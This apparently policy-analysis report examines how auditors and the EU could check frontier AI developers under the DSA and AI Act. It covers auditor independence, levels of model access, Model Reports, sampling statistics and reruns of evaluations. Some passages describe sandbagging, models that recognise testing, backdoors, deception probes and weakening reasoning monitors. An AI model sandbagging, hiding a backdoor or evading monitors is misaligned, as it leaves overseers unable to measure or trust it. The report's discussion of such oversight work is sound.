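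An auditor's conclusion can be compared directly with a final Commission decision on only a few duties. The AliExpress audit gave no opinion on the duties that mattered most. If AI auditors also gave no opinion on duties under formal investigation, an investigation of a frontier developer would remove the most useful part of its next audit.

### Whether a paid auditor can be independent

X's change of auditor is the best evidence for the complaint that companies should not choose and pay their own auditors. The 2024 regulation prohibits a company from influencing an auditor's methods or conclusions, including through contractual incentives, but the company can still hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor who wants to keep the client therefore has a reason to avoid harsh conclusions.

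Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports by late 2025, however, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. Auditors issued 19 negative opinions in one year, so they evidently do criticise the companies that pay them. It is less clear whether they are equally critical on broad duties such as Article 35, where a negative conclusion is expensive for the client and easier to dispute. In the first round, X was the only service with a negative conclusion on systemic risk.

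*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists rotating audit firms and publicly funded auditors among the alternatives that have received too little attention. Rotation, which some other EU audit regimes already require, prevents an auditor from becoming too close to a client, but X dropped FTI after one critical report. A fixed term of three or four years would have helped more, since X could not have ended the relationship so early.

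In June 2025 the Commission also accepted binding commitments from AliExpress on other parts of the case. These require AliExpress to report regularly to an independent monitoring trustee, who reports to the Commission every year, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission could ask for a similar arrangement when it accepts commitments from an AI provider under Article 93 of the AI Act.

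### Vague criteria and company evidence

A DSA auditor's criteria start from the benchmarks that the company uses to monitor its own compliance. If the auditor criticises a benchmark but deems the company compliant for meeting it, the conclusion is still "positive with comments". The same would happen in AI if the California company decided that blocking 90% of dangerous requests was good enough, and an auditor confirmed the 90% and only suggested a higher target.

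Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors handled identical duties in the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Under one duty, platforms must not show advertising based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. For Facebook and Instagram, EY treated the age users had entered as reasonable certainty. For YouTube, EY reported that it had validated the sorting of minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or error rate.

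The platforms must also let users change how the recommender system chooses content. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after a change of settings and concluded that the settings worked. KPMG wrote that it could not obtain enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its systems during the year. TikTok got the worse result, although its auditor had been more open about what it did not know. An AI company could wrongly conclude that it should choose an auditor who writes less about uncertainty.

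The researchers read only four reports, all in their public versions, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. Still, a reader who has only the public report cannot tell whether the auditors tested carefully or just glanced at a settings page.

The researchers propose testing the platforms from outside with simulated users. An auditor could create accounts for teenagers and adults, give them the same interests and compare the advertising they receive. The auditor would then depend less on the platform's explanations, which can be wrong. An earlier study they cite found that TikTok explained 34% of the videos shown to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

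Auditors already have the legal power to run such tests. The European Commission mentions simulated environments, data scraping and adversarial testing in the 2024 regulation. Auditors must always test the company's internal controls, but they have to test compliance with the duty itself only if they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary. An auditor who is too trusting will therefore run fewer tests and have fewer chances to discover the mistake.

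Auditors can fairly reply that the law gives them very little guidance on criteria. Deloitte observed that platforms had interpreted the same terms differently, and KPMG saw a need for more guidance on systemic risk. But the lack of guidance also makes audits easy to pass. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on rules for disclosing influencer marketing and found that all had passed, even though their auditors understood the duty differently and some checked it more rigorously than others.

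Guidance can help. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and most companies now compare their practices with them. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that very detailed rules would also have drawbacks, because platforms differ and change quickly. For AI models, even the Code of Practice leaves each signatory to define the acceptable level of risk.

### A market of three firms

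Because so few firms do most of the audits, a shared industry position can determine what the public learns about most of the large platforms. The coalition's guidance on disclaimers had that effect in the first round. The legal scholar Daniel Holznagel has argued that the legal basis for these disclaimers is doubtful. The 2024 regulation allows an auditor to give no conclusion if it cannot reach reasonable assurance, but an open investigation does not by itself prevent an auditor from examining the available evidence. By December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed the question.

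The Commission states in the regulation's recitals that audits are one of several sources of information for regulators. It also tried to widen the audit market by allowing consortiums and subcontractors. Large firms still have an advantage because they can staff a yearly audit of a whole platform, and many already did business with the platform companies. In AI evaluation, specialist laboratories could compete on testing, but few could check a company's copyright policy or incident records across a full year.

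### What a DSA audit of ChatGPT would cover

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* calls it the first generative AI service under the DSA's strictest rules. In October it was still the only chatbot among the additions to the Commission's list, according to the updated overview of the law in *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

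OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The first audit period starts four months after the Commission notified OpenAI, and the auditor must finish within a year after that. The first report is so due around the end of 2027 or the start of 2028, and the public may not see it until spring 2028.

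The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer either by searching the web or from the model alone (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). The search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that the DSA duties will apply to this function, but that it is unsettled whether they cover ordinary chat. They think OpenAI may have to assess chat as a "related system" of the search engine.

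They also argue that the risk assessment can reach the model, since its training data and design affect the answers people get from a search. That argument is sound but limited. An auditor could ask whether OpenAI had considered how the model chooses sources during an election, and could test the answers. The 2024 regulation mentions chat functions based on large language models. For these, auditors should first assess the company's controls and then choose tests according to how robust those controls are.

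But the auditor would be checking compliance with the DSA. Suppose the California company's chatbot had the same designation:

| Question about the company | Would a DSA audit cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| Has it assessed whether search answers could mislead voters? | Yes |
| Does it protect minors who use the search function? | Yes |
| Could long conversations without a web search harm a user's mental health? | Unsettled |
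| Does the training data make search answers less reliable? | Probably, if this contributes to a systemic risk under the DSA |
| Do safeguards work for business customers who use the model outside the chatbot? | No, unless they are also part of the designated service |
| Has it met the AI Act's duty to protect the model's weights from theft? | No |
| Did it report a serious incident to the AI Office on time? | No |

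A good audit result for the chatbot would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in another product, which may lack the chatbot's filters. The AI Office also could not treat that result as proof of compliance with Article 55. It could still use parts of the audit, such as evidence that the company had changed a safeguard without telling its own compliance staff.

Some DSA auditors already have to deal with AI built into the services they audit. The Commission is investigating X over sexualised images of people that its chatbot Grok generated without their consent. According to Scott and Jahangir, X discussed such images in its 2026 risk assessment mostly as material made elsewhere. An auditor who started only from X's description of the risk could easily miss X's own tool.

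### Audit schemes in the United States

Under a law signed in July 2026, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes this as the first such requirement in any US state. The law is similar to those in California and New York, under which developers publish their own safety frameworks. If auditors only had to check whether a company had followed its framework, a company with an undemanding framework could pass. Audits based on a platform's own benchmarks have the same weakness. Before relying on an Illinois report, the AI Office would need to know who chose the auditor and how much of the report the company had withheld.

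The White House scheme is voluntary and starts sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies hire their own auditors, as under the DSA. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so a company may have to choose an auditor before it knows what the auditor will check.

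A voluntary commitment to the White House gives European regulators no right to see an auditor's report. They may not need that right, because the Commission could use Article 91 of the AI Act to demand the report. For example, it could demand an American auditor's report on how the California company protects the October model's weights.

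## How much access an auditor needs

An auditor could examine the October model through an ordinary customer account, or work in the California company's offices with access to the weights, the internal test results and the engineers who ran the tests. Deeper access costs the company more and exposes it to more risk, so an auditor should know which questions justify it.

### From a customer account to the company's files

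With a customer account, an auditor can send requests through the API and test a company's claim that its safeguards stop 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack. If the auditor sends 1,000 such requests, about ten should get through. If 60 do, the claim fails for that set of requests, and the company has to explain why its own set was easier. But the auditor can't use the account to find out how dangerous the model would be in the hands of someone who got past the safeguards, because a refusal hides what the model can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on the number of requests may leave an evaluator with too few results for a sound statistical conclusion.

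A richer API also returns the model's reasoning text and its raw output probabilities. The reasoning text is what the model writes before it answers, and companies often hide it from customers. An auditor who can read it can probably tell whether the model tried a task and failed or declined to try, and therefore whether a low score in the Model Report reflects a lack of ability.

Access to a model's token probabilities helps an auditor measure rare behaviour. A language model writes in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a particular reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who repeats the request 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With the probabilities, the auditor can calculate that one-in-10,000 rate in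 a single run, at least if the reply is short, its wording is known and no long reasoning comes before it.

Neither kind of output can show whether the company is right to rely on monitoring the model's reasoning, because the text may leave out what produced the answer. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). OpenAI released the model anyway and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard.

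A helpful-only version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, lets the auditor check whether the company has understated the model's abilities. Without one, testers have to guess whether the model could have done the tasks it refused. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's abilities, it counted refusals as successes. Martino Lena considers this defensible, but points out that it is a choice about which error to prefer. A helpful-only version removes most of the guesswork, but it can't show whether the safeguards work on the version customers buy. An auditor who has to judge both the danger and the safeguards therefore needs both versions.

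An auditor can go further by fine-tuning the model, which means training it on new examples, perhaps a few hundred solved hacking exercises, and then testing it again. This can show whether the safeguards survive an attacker who does the same, which matters most if the company lets customers fine-tune the model or publishes the weights. It also gives a more reliable upper estimate of the model's abilities. However, if the fine-tuned model behaves badly, the auditor's training may be the cause, so the result can't show whether the unmodified model lives up to the company's claims.

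With access to the weights, an auditor can study what happens inside the model. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes while it works on a request, and gradients show how a small change in any of its internal numbers would affect the output. An auditor can train a probe, a simple classifier that looks for signs of deception in the activations, or change the activations to see whether a hidden ability appears. Finding one shows that a model with low scores could have done better, but finding none doesn't rule that out. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that these methods had proved most useful on open models and that no outside evaluator had yet tried them on a closed one.

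An auditor checking whether a company reported incidents on time needs the incident log and access to the people who kept it, but may not need the model. Documents also help with model tests, but companies can disclose very different amounts. At the low end, OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. At the high end, an auditor would get the full internal reports and transcripts and could use them to check such a statement. Even complete files can't show whether the model has a dangerous ability that nobody at the company thought to test for.

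One kind of access doesn't replace another. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Even with the whole training dataset, an evaluator whose access to the model is limited to inputs and outputs would find a backdoor very hard to detect.

### Three access levels and the Code's Appendix 3.4

The Code applies the same standard to in-house and outside testers. Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's safety chapter requires that evaluation teams have adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, raw outputs and reasoning text, as well as the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. Teams must also have relevant information, enough time and computing power, and engineering support to find bugs or refusals that make the model look weaker than it is.

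The words "as appropriate" give a company wide discretion. Charnock and colleagues tried to make the phrase more concrete by defining three access levels and matching each to one of the Code's standards for what counts as appropriate.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, reasoning text, helpful-only version, copies from different stages of training, safety filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, description and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
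| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, output probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, responses of the safety filters | AL1 plus settings for tools and sampling, detailed description of test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to activations, gradients and safety filters, and fine-tuning towards goals the evaluator defines | AL2 plus breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

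They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result or when technical tools can protect the company's secrets. The smaller version that the California company plans for January might need only AL1, while the October model would be a good fit for AL2.

The match is an interpretation, and the levels are based only on what companies have made public about access. Treating AL1 as the Code's minimum may be too generous to companies. In the Code's first recital, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. On that reading, AL2 would be the normal starting point for a risky model, and a company that offered less would have to explain why. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly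 within reach" for frontier companies.

Appendix 3.4 gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most systemic risks and methods. Outside testers who started on Monday 14 September would have had until Friday 9 October. Because this is an example and not a fixed minimum, a company could argue that a familiar, automated test needs less time. But evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious weaknesses.

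Before a release, a company may still be changing the model while outsiders test it, so the version they examine may differ from the one it sells. This is easier to avoid after release, because the auditor can ask the company to keep one version available and unchanged until the audit is finished, even if customers have moved to an update.

### What the Commission can order

For an evaluation under Article 92, the Commission can set the terms of access itself rather than accept what the company offers. Under Article 2 of the European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755, the decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline for providing them. The decision can also set minimum technical requirements, including speed. An evaluation with 100,000 test runs of 10,000 tokens each would need a billion tokens, which would take more than eleven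 days at 1,000 tokens a second and a little over one day at 10,000.

Access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. It may include source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. It may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider" and can go further. If the company's engineers use a helpful-only version, the Commission can ask for it. Uuk wanted the regulation to state explicitly that the Commission can examine a model both with and without its safeguards. The final text doesn't, so a company that has never made a helpful-only version could dispute whether it must create one.

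The company must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. A request limit that stopped a test halfway through would probably break this rule, as would a filter that changed the experts' prompts without telling them. The word "materially" allows for inconveniences such as a security check at the door.

The Commission can order the company to switch off logging of the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A company that knew the test questions could train the model to answer them well without making it safer. Signatories to the Code also may not store or analyse outside evaluators' inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission.

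Turning off every log would create other problems, because the company needs some records to notice if someone is copying the weights, and the experts need records to defend their findings. A sensible order would let the company log connections and file transfers but not the contents of the tests, which the experts would record in full themselves.

The regulation does not specify how long experts may keep their access. The deadline in the decision is only the date by which the company must provide it. Uuk had asked for evaluation periods that reflect the model's complexity and risk, with a power to extend them. The Commission can still write a suitable period into each decision, and that period should start on the day the access works.

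### Whether access has improved

When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, limited access restricted what it could conclude. Uuk quotes METR's warning that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that the model could have deliberately done worse than it was able to. METR also had "limited access to information about the model" that it needed to interpret the results. It therefore couldn't rule out that o3 was capable of more than it showed in the tests.

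Later that year, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a quarter of the period in the Code's example. Charnock and colleagues found some progress by January 2026. A few evaluators had read reasoning text or worked for longer, and OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters and details of known weaknesses. But access remained inconsistent, and evaluators often couldn't verify what companies told them.

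The assessors in OpenAI's November pilot have much more time, four months in Apollo's case, though not the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

In 2026, Anthropic did not give the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, but a few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Martino Lena accepts that Anthropic could have made either decision in good faith, but objects to relying on companies' goodwill for work that regulators should do. European authorities had even less access. When Anthropic limited an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners, only the UK institute could test it directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

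Access has improved for evaluators whom a leading company invites, but companies still decide who gets it and for which model. Evaluation has also become harder. In an October interview relayed by InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026), Virkkunen said that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly difficult to evaluate, and that proper testing took skilled people, experience and enough time. Models that recognise when they are being tested add to the difficulty.

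Martino Lena also doubts that more access would be enough, because evaluators with excellent access may still be grading a model against the company's own definition of "safe". Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make such judgements. Companies would state each decision and the reasons for it. An auditor could then challenge, for example, the decision to stop testing after a certain number of attempts, which can look like a fact about the method in a technical report.

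### The objections from providers

The theft of weights is the most serious risk for a provider. A thief could run the model indefinitely without the company's filters, and no court order would bring the copy back. An evaluator can also learn about the weights without having the file. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which output probabilities revealed the size of a model's internal layers, and they warn that activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of the weights. A helpful-only version is itself dangerous because a dishonest evaluator could use it to prepare a real cyberattack.

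An evaluator can run most white-box tests while the weights stay on the company's own servers, by requesting activations or running experiments through a special API. This answers the simplest form of the objection, but the company still has to limit how much an evaluator could reconstruct from the results.

On-site work gives the company more control, because it can use a guarded room, escorts and personnel checks, as firms in other industries do when inspectors visit. But the auditor has to spend weeks in California and loses privacy, since the company can see who comes, when, and perhaps which experiments they run. This arrangement is reasonable for examining activations but excessive for reading the results of old tests.

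A provider can make copying harder by supplying the hardware, such as a laptop that connects only to its own network. It can also give the evaluator an account that expires automatically and opens only the files needed for the job. But a provider that controls the laptop could record everything the evaluator types, and the evaluator would have trouble proving it. Outside evaluators should therefore be able to inspect the laptop's settings or have a third party configure it. The Commission's experts can also rely on an order requiring the provider to switch off logging.

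Secure enclaves could protect both the company's model weights and the auditor's secret test questions. An enclave is a sealed part of a processor that runs a program without letting the computer's operator read the data inside. Each side would load its own data, and only the agreed results would come out. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate. Enclaves, for instance, require all parties to be online at the same time. The auditor would also need evidence that the weights inside were those of the model on sale, which an enclave alone can't provide. For now, enclaves suit short tests on a fixed set of questions better than weeks of open-ended work by an expert who keeps changing the experiment.

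Confidentiality agreements protect trade secrets better than they protect weights. They give professionals a strong reason not to pass on a training method, but they do little to stop a spy from stealing weights. Trade secrets can still leak, because an evaluator who has seen how one developer filters its training data may draw on that knowledge when advising another, even without copying any documents. Companies can reduce this risk by showing each evaluator only what the task requires.

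The Code also lets signatories run background checks on outside evaluators who might get access to unreleased weights. These checks are fair for people who could steal the weights, but a company could use vague criteria to keep out a critic. If a company rejects someone, the auditor should ask for the criteria and the reason.

The staff time needed to provide access is a more ordinary objection, and harder to remove. Someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, and the safeguards described above add to the work. A single contact person and standard terms would help, because the two sides would not have to negotiate every evaluation from the beginning. The burden would still be greater for a small provider than for Google.

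Delay matters much less after release. Four weeks of outside testing before release can hold up a launch, but the October model is already on sale, and the company can keep selling it during the audit unless the Commission has ordered otherwise. If the company tells the auditor in December that there is no time, it is really objecting to having to assign staff to the audit.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies can probably manage the security and staffing problems. They note that companies already undergo voluntary outside assessments, which suggests that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the companies chose what access to give, and most of it was limited to inputs and outputs. It gives little indication of how hard it would be to secure and staff weeks of work on activations. The case for access to reasoning text, old test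 results and helpful-only versions is stronger, since none of these requires the weights to leave the company's premises.

### Staff who may not feel free to talk

Files contain only what people wrote down. To learn which tests the company abandoned, or why an engineer doubted a result, the auditor has to ask staff and rely on them to answer candidly.

Suppose the California company dismisses an engineer who told an outside evaluator about an abandoned test. The company says the engineer broke its rules on sensitive information, but the engineer says answering evaluators' questions was part of the job.

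Companies have good reasons to control sensitive information, including information about how to defeat their safeguards. But engineers who have seen a colleague lose a job after talking to one evaluator may tell the next one less, whatever the real cause was.

The auditor can reduce the problem before the work starts by asking the company to confirm in writing which subjects staff may discuss without seeking permission each time, and to promise not to penalise honest answers. The auditor should choose whom to interview, speak to them without a manager present, and ask several people the same question, then compare their answers with the records. These steps will not reassure an employee who distrusts the company's promise.

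The Commission has broad powers, but Article 2 of the procedural regulation, which covers access to the model, does not mention interviews. The Commission can demand written answers under Article 91, but the company's lawyers will probably review them first and may remove any doubts its engineers expressed.

### Hungary's plan for EU teams inside laboratories

Hungary has proposed giving EU experts a more permanent place inside the companies. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, describes an informal discussion paper from October that calls for a Frontier AI Safety Team, or FAST. Its members could join a company while it was still developing and testing a model. They would assess the model's risks and slow or stop its development if they considered it too risky.

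Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, promoted the idea on 1 December before a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels. He noted that Amodei had just made similar proposals for outside experts, but argued that governments had to take them up because voluntary commitments by developers were not enough.

A team based at the company would hear about a failed test when it happened, and staff might speak more openly to people they saw every day. The team wouldn't have to wait for one of the two grounds for an Article 92 evaluation. But placing a team at each company would take far more people than the EU has now. Six experts at each of seven companies would make 42, about as many as work in the AI Office's whole safety unit.

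The power to stop development would almost certainly need a new law. Under Article 93, the Commission can demand safeguards or take a model off the EU market, but it can't halt a training run in California. Most frontier laboratories are in the United States, so an EU team would need the company's consent or an agreement between governments to work there. Tanács wants the EU to seek an international agreement on safe AI development, which could allow this.

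FAST would also create a conflict of interest. Experts who had cleared a model during development would have a reason to defend that judgement once the model was on sale. If the Commission later had to evaluate the model, it should appoint people who had not been on the team.

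## Checking the documents and repeating the tests

Once an auditor has access, they next turn the company's duties into questions that evidence can answer. Some duties are almost in that form already. The Code's Transparency chapter (reproduced in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*) gives a signatory 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, to answer firms that need more information about a model they build on. If the Lisbon firm asked on 3 November which contract clauses the October model tends to misread, the California company had until 17 November to reply. The auditor can pick some of these requests at random from the company's inbox and compare the dates of the requests and replies.

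Most duties take more work to check. Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity, and nobody can measure adequacy directly. The auditor has to find a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, then decide what evidence would settle it and what result would count as failure. The auditor should write this down before seeing any results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends registering the plan, as scientists do, so that nobody can change the test to suit the results.

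| Claim | Evidence | Method | What would count as failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The training-data summary lists the main sources | Dataset inventory, crawler logs, licences | Trace sources from the summary to the inventory and back | A large source is missing, or the logs contradict a "no" |
| Training used the stated amount of energy | Meter readings, chip-hours | Recalculate from the training compute | A gap that the company's assumptions cannot explain |
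| The model scored 31% on a hacking test | Tasks, code, settings, raw outputs | Run the test again under the same conditions | A difference larger than chance allows, with no other explanation |
| Safeguards stop 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack | Raw results, filter settings | Send new requests, including disguised ones, to the version on sale | Clearly more than 1% get through |
| The company reported every serious incident on time | Support tickets, security alerts, reports to the AI Office | Trace a sample of tickets and alerts to the reports | A serious incident is missing or late |
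| A smaller model is "similarly safe" | All benchmark scores for both models | Run the benchmarks on both | A material rise in ability, or a new way to cause harm |
| The Model Report is up to date | Release log, the report's changelog | Match each change in the model to an update | A material change went on sale first |
| Outside evaluators had adequate access | Contracts, access logs, the evaluators' own account | Compare the three | The evaluators lacked something the company says it gave them |

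An auditor who checks each incident report against the company's log can find mistakes in the reports, but not incidents that the company failed to report. To find those, the auditor has to start from records that staff made for other reasons, such as support tickets, and check whether the company reported the incidents they describe.

Dates need to be checked with the same care. Under the European Commission's safety chapter, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. If the California company's log gives that date as 6 November and the report went out on 10 November, the report appears to be on time. But if a support ticket shows that staff already knew on 2 November, the report was three days late. The company must also send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within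 60 days after that.

Auditors can check the stated energy use with a rough calculation. Annex XI of the Act requires companies to document the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and a company that doesn't know the figure may base it on computing resources. Training the October model took 3 × 10^25 operations. If each chip averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second, training took about 21 million chip-hours. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of servers and cooling, it used about 29 gigawatt-hours. Because the assumptions are rough, a stated figure of 25 gigawatt-hours could easily be right. A figure of 5 gigawatt-hours would need an explanation, perhaps that the company had left out cooling or counted only the final training run.

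If the evidence for a claim never existed, the auditor should say so and reach no conclusion on that claim. But if a company withholds access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an adverse inference, as they may in other kinds of audit. Otherwise a company could avoid a likely failure by withholding the file, leaving the auditor unable to reach a conclusion.

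### Reading the Model Report

The Model Report is a signatory's argument to the AI Office that its model is safe enough to sell. In it, the company must justify in detail why it considers the systemic risks acceptable and how much safety margin it has allowed. It must explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

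An auditor should read that list first, because it is the company's own record of what would prove its justification wrong. The California company might have written that its justification fails if a general method of getting past its cyberattack filters becomes public. The auditor can then search the forums where people trade such methods and test any they find. If the list contains only unlikely events, such as a foreign army seizing a data centre, the auditor should ask why the company left out more likely ones.

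The report also has to describe the model versions on sale and how their safeguards and risks differ. It must include the system prompt, which is the set of instructions a model receives before a user types anything. These details let the auditor confirm that the model tested matches the one on sale.

For each evaluation, the company must describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, meaning the technical work of drawing out the model's full abilities. It must also give human results for comparison where they exist. The report must compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when the model's abilities are fully drawn out. If the difference is large, the case for release depends mainly on the safeguards, and the auditor should focus on them.

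The company must include in its report all results "relevant to understanding the systemic risks", and it judges which results are relevant. An auditor with access to the company's computing records can list every evaluation the company ran before release and ask about any missing from the report. A result may be missing for an innocent reason, such as a software bug that spoiled the run. But if the company ran a test four times and reported only the lowest score, the report is misleading even though that score is genuine.

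External reports also belong in the Model Report, including any available from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. A company that used an outside evaluator must explain its choice, and one that used none must show that an exemption applied. A company that used evaluators must also describe the access and resources it gave them, or arrange for them to tell the AI Office directly. The auditor should speak to the evaluators in either case, because "the evaluator had access to the model for testing" could mean four weeks with a helpful-only version or an afternoon with a customer account.

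The duty to update gives an auditor the most to do after release. A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined. A serious incident, a near miss, a new tool or a better test method can be enough. If the company changes the model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the new risk assessment and the update before it puts the change on sale. For example, if the California company wants to let the October model run programs on customers' servers from January, it must finish both before then. The company must get the update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more if it considers the company to be acting in good faith and already has an interim report.

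A company's most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months. If the October model went on sale on 12 October and the AI Office received its report that day, the next report is due by 12 April 2027. The company can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the current model counts as "similarly safe" for every identified risk.

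Gradual change is the hardest to catch. A company may adjust a model every week, and each adjustment may be too small to require an update. The auditor should therefore compare the December version with the one described in the report, not with the version from the week before. The Transparency chapter helps with this comparison by requiring signatories to keep earlier versions of their model documentation and protect them from unintended alterations.

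Outsiders can do almost none of this. The AI Office gets the report unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### What five samples can reveal

For each relevant evaluation, the Model Report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. According to the Commission's safety chapter, these samples are meant to help others interpret the results independently. Five are often enough for that, because even a few samples can reveal common faults, such as the scoring program marking correct answers as wrong or the model repeatedly running out of time.

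Rare faults are another matter. If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of all outputs, one random sample misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* samples all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a fault appears in 1% of outputs, the chance that five samples include it is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. A reader of the Model Report would miss the fault about 19 times out of 20.

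| How often the fault occurs | Chance of seeing it in 5 samples | Chance of seeing it in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 41% | More than 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1.0% | 29,956 |

The last column comes from setting the formula equal to 0.95 and solving for *n*, which gives ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up. For small *p*, this is close to 3/*p*. An auditor who finds no faults can use the same formula to put an upper limit on the fault rate. With 95% confidence, the rate is below about 0.1% after 3,000 samples without a fault, but only below about 45% after five.

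Even at a rate of 0.1%, a model that answers ten million requests a day would produce the fault 10,000 times a day. That would be tolerable if the fault were a misplaced comma, but not if it were working instructions for an attack.

The formula assumes that the samples are independent and representative. Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 transcripts, 100 attempts at each of 30 tasks. If the fault depends on the task and affects one task in a thousand, the auditor has only 30 independent cases, and the chance of finding the fault is about 3%, not 95%. The samples also have to come from the outputs the auditor wants to draw conclusions about. Random samples from a hacking test don't measure the rate of faults in medical advice.

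Reviewers must also recognise the fault. If they notice it only half the time, they need 5,990 samples for a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs in 0.1% of them. Long transcripts make this worse because a tired reviewer can easily skip the one line that matters in an agent's eight-hour session.

The AI Office can ask for "a sufficiently large number" of further random samples and can use the table to choose the number. It should also ask how the company drew the samples, because five transcripts that an employee chose in good faith as typical are not a random sample. The safest method is for the auditor to choose the samples from a complete, numbered list of outputs. If the company draws them, it should record the random seed, the starting number that lets someone else repeat the draw.

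### Running an evaluation again

A rerun is informative only if the auditor knows what has stayed the same. The Commission's safety chapter defines reproducibility as getting consistent results with the same input data, code, computational techniques and test conditions. For a language model, this means that the auditor needs to fix at least:

- the exact model version, including any filters or system prompt;
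- the tasks and the wording of every instruction;
- the tools the model can use, and the version of each;
- the computing budget, including time, tokens and attempts per task;
- the scoring rules, especially for refusals and crashes.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change a score. A model that solves a task on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. If the company allowed ten attempts and the auditor allows one, they may correctly report 65% and 10% for the same model.

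Confirming the version is hard because a company can change the model without changing the name customers see. If the company cooperates, the auditor can compare a digital fingerprint of the weights file with the one in the deployment records. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using statistical signatures to compare patterns in the outputs of the tested model with those of the model on sale. The auditor should also compare the settings around the model, because a company can alter the risk considerably without changing the weights, by relaxing a filter or sending some customers' requests to a different model.

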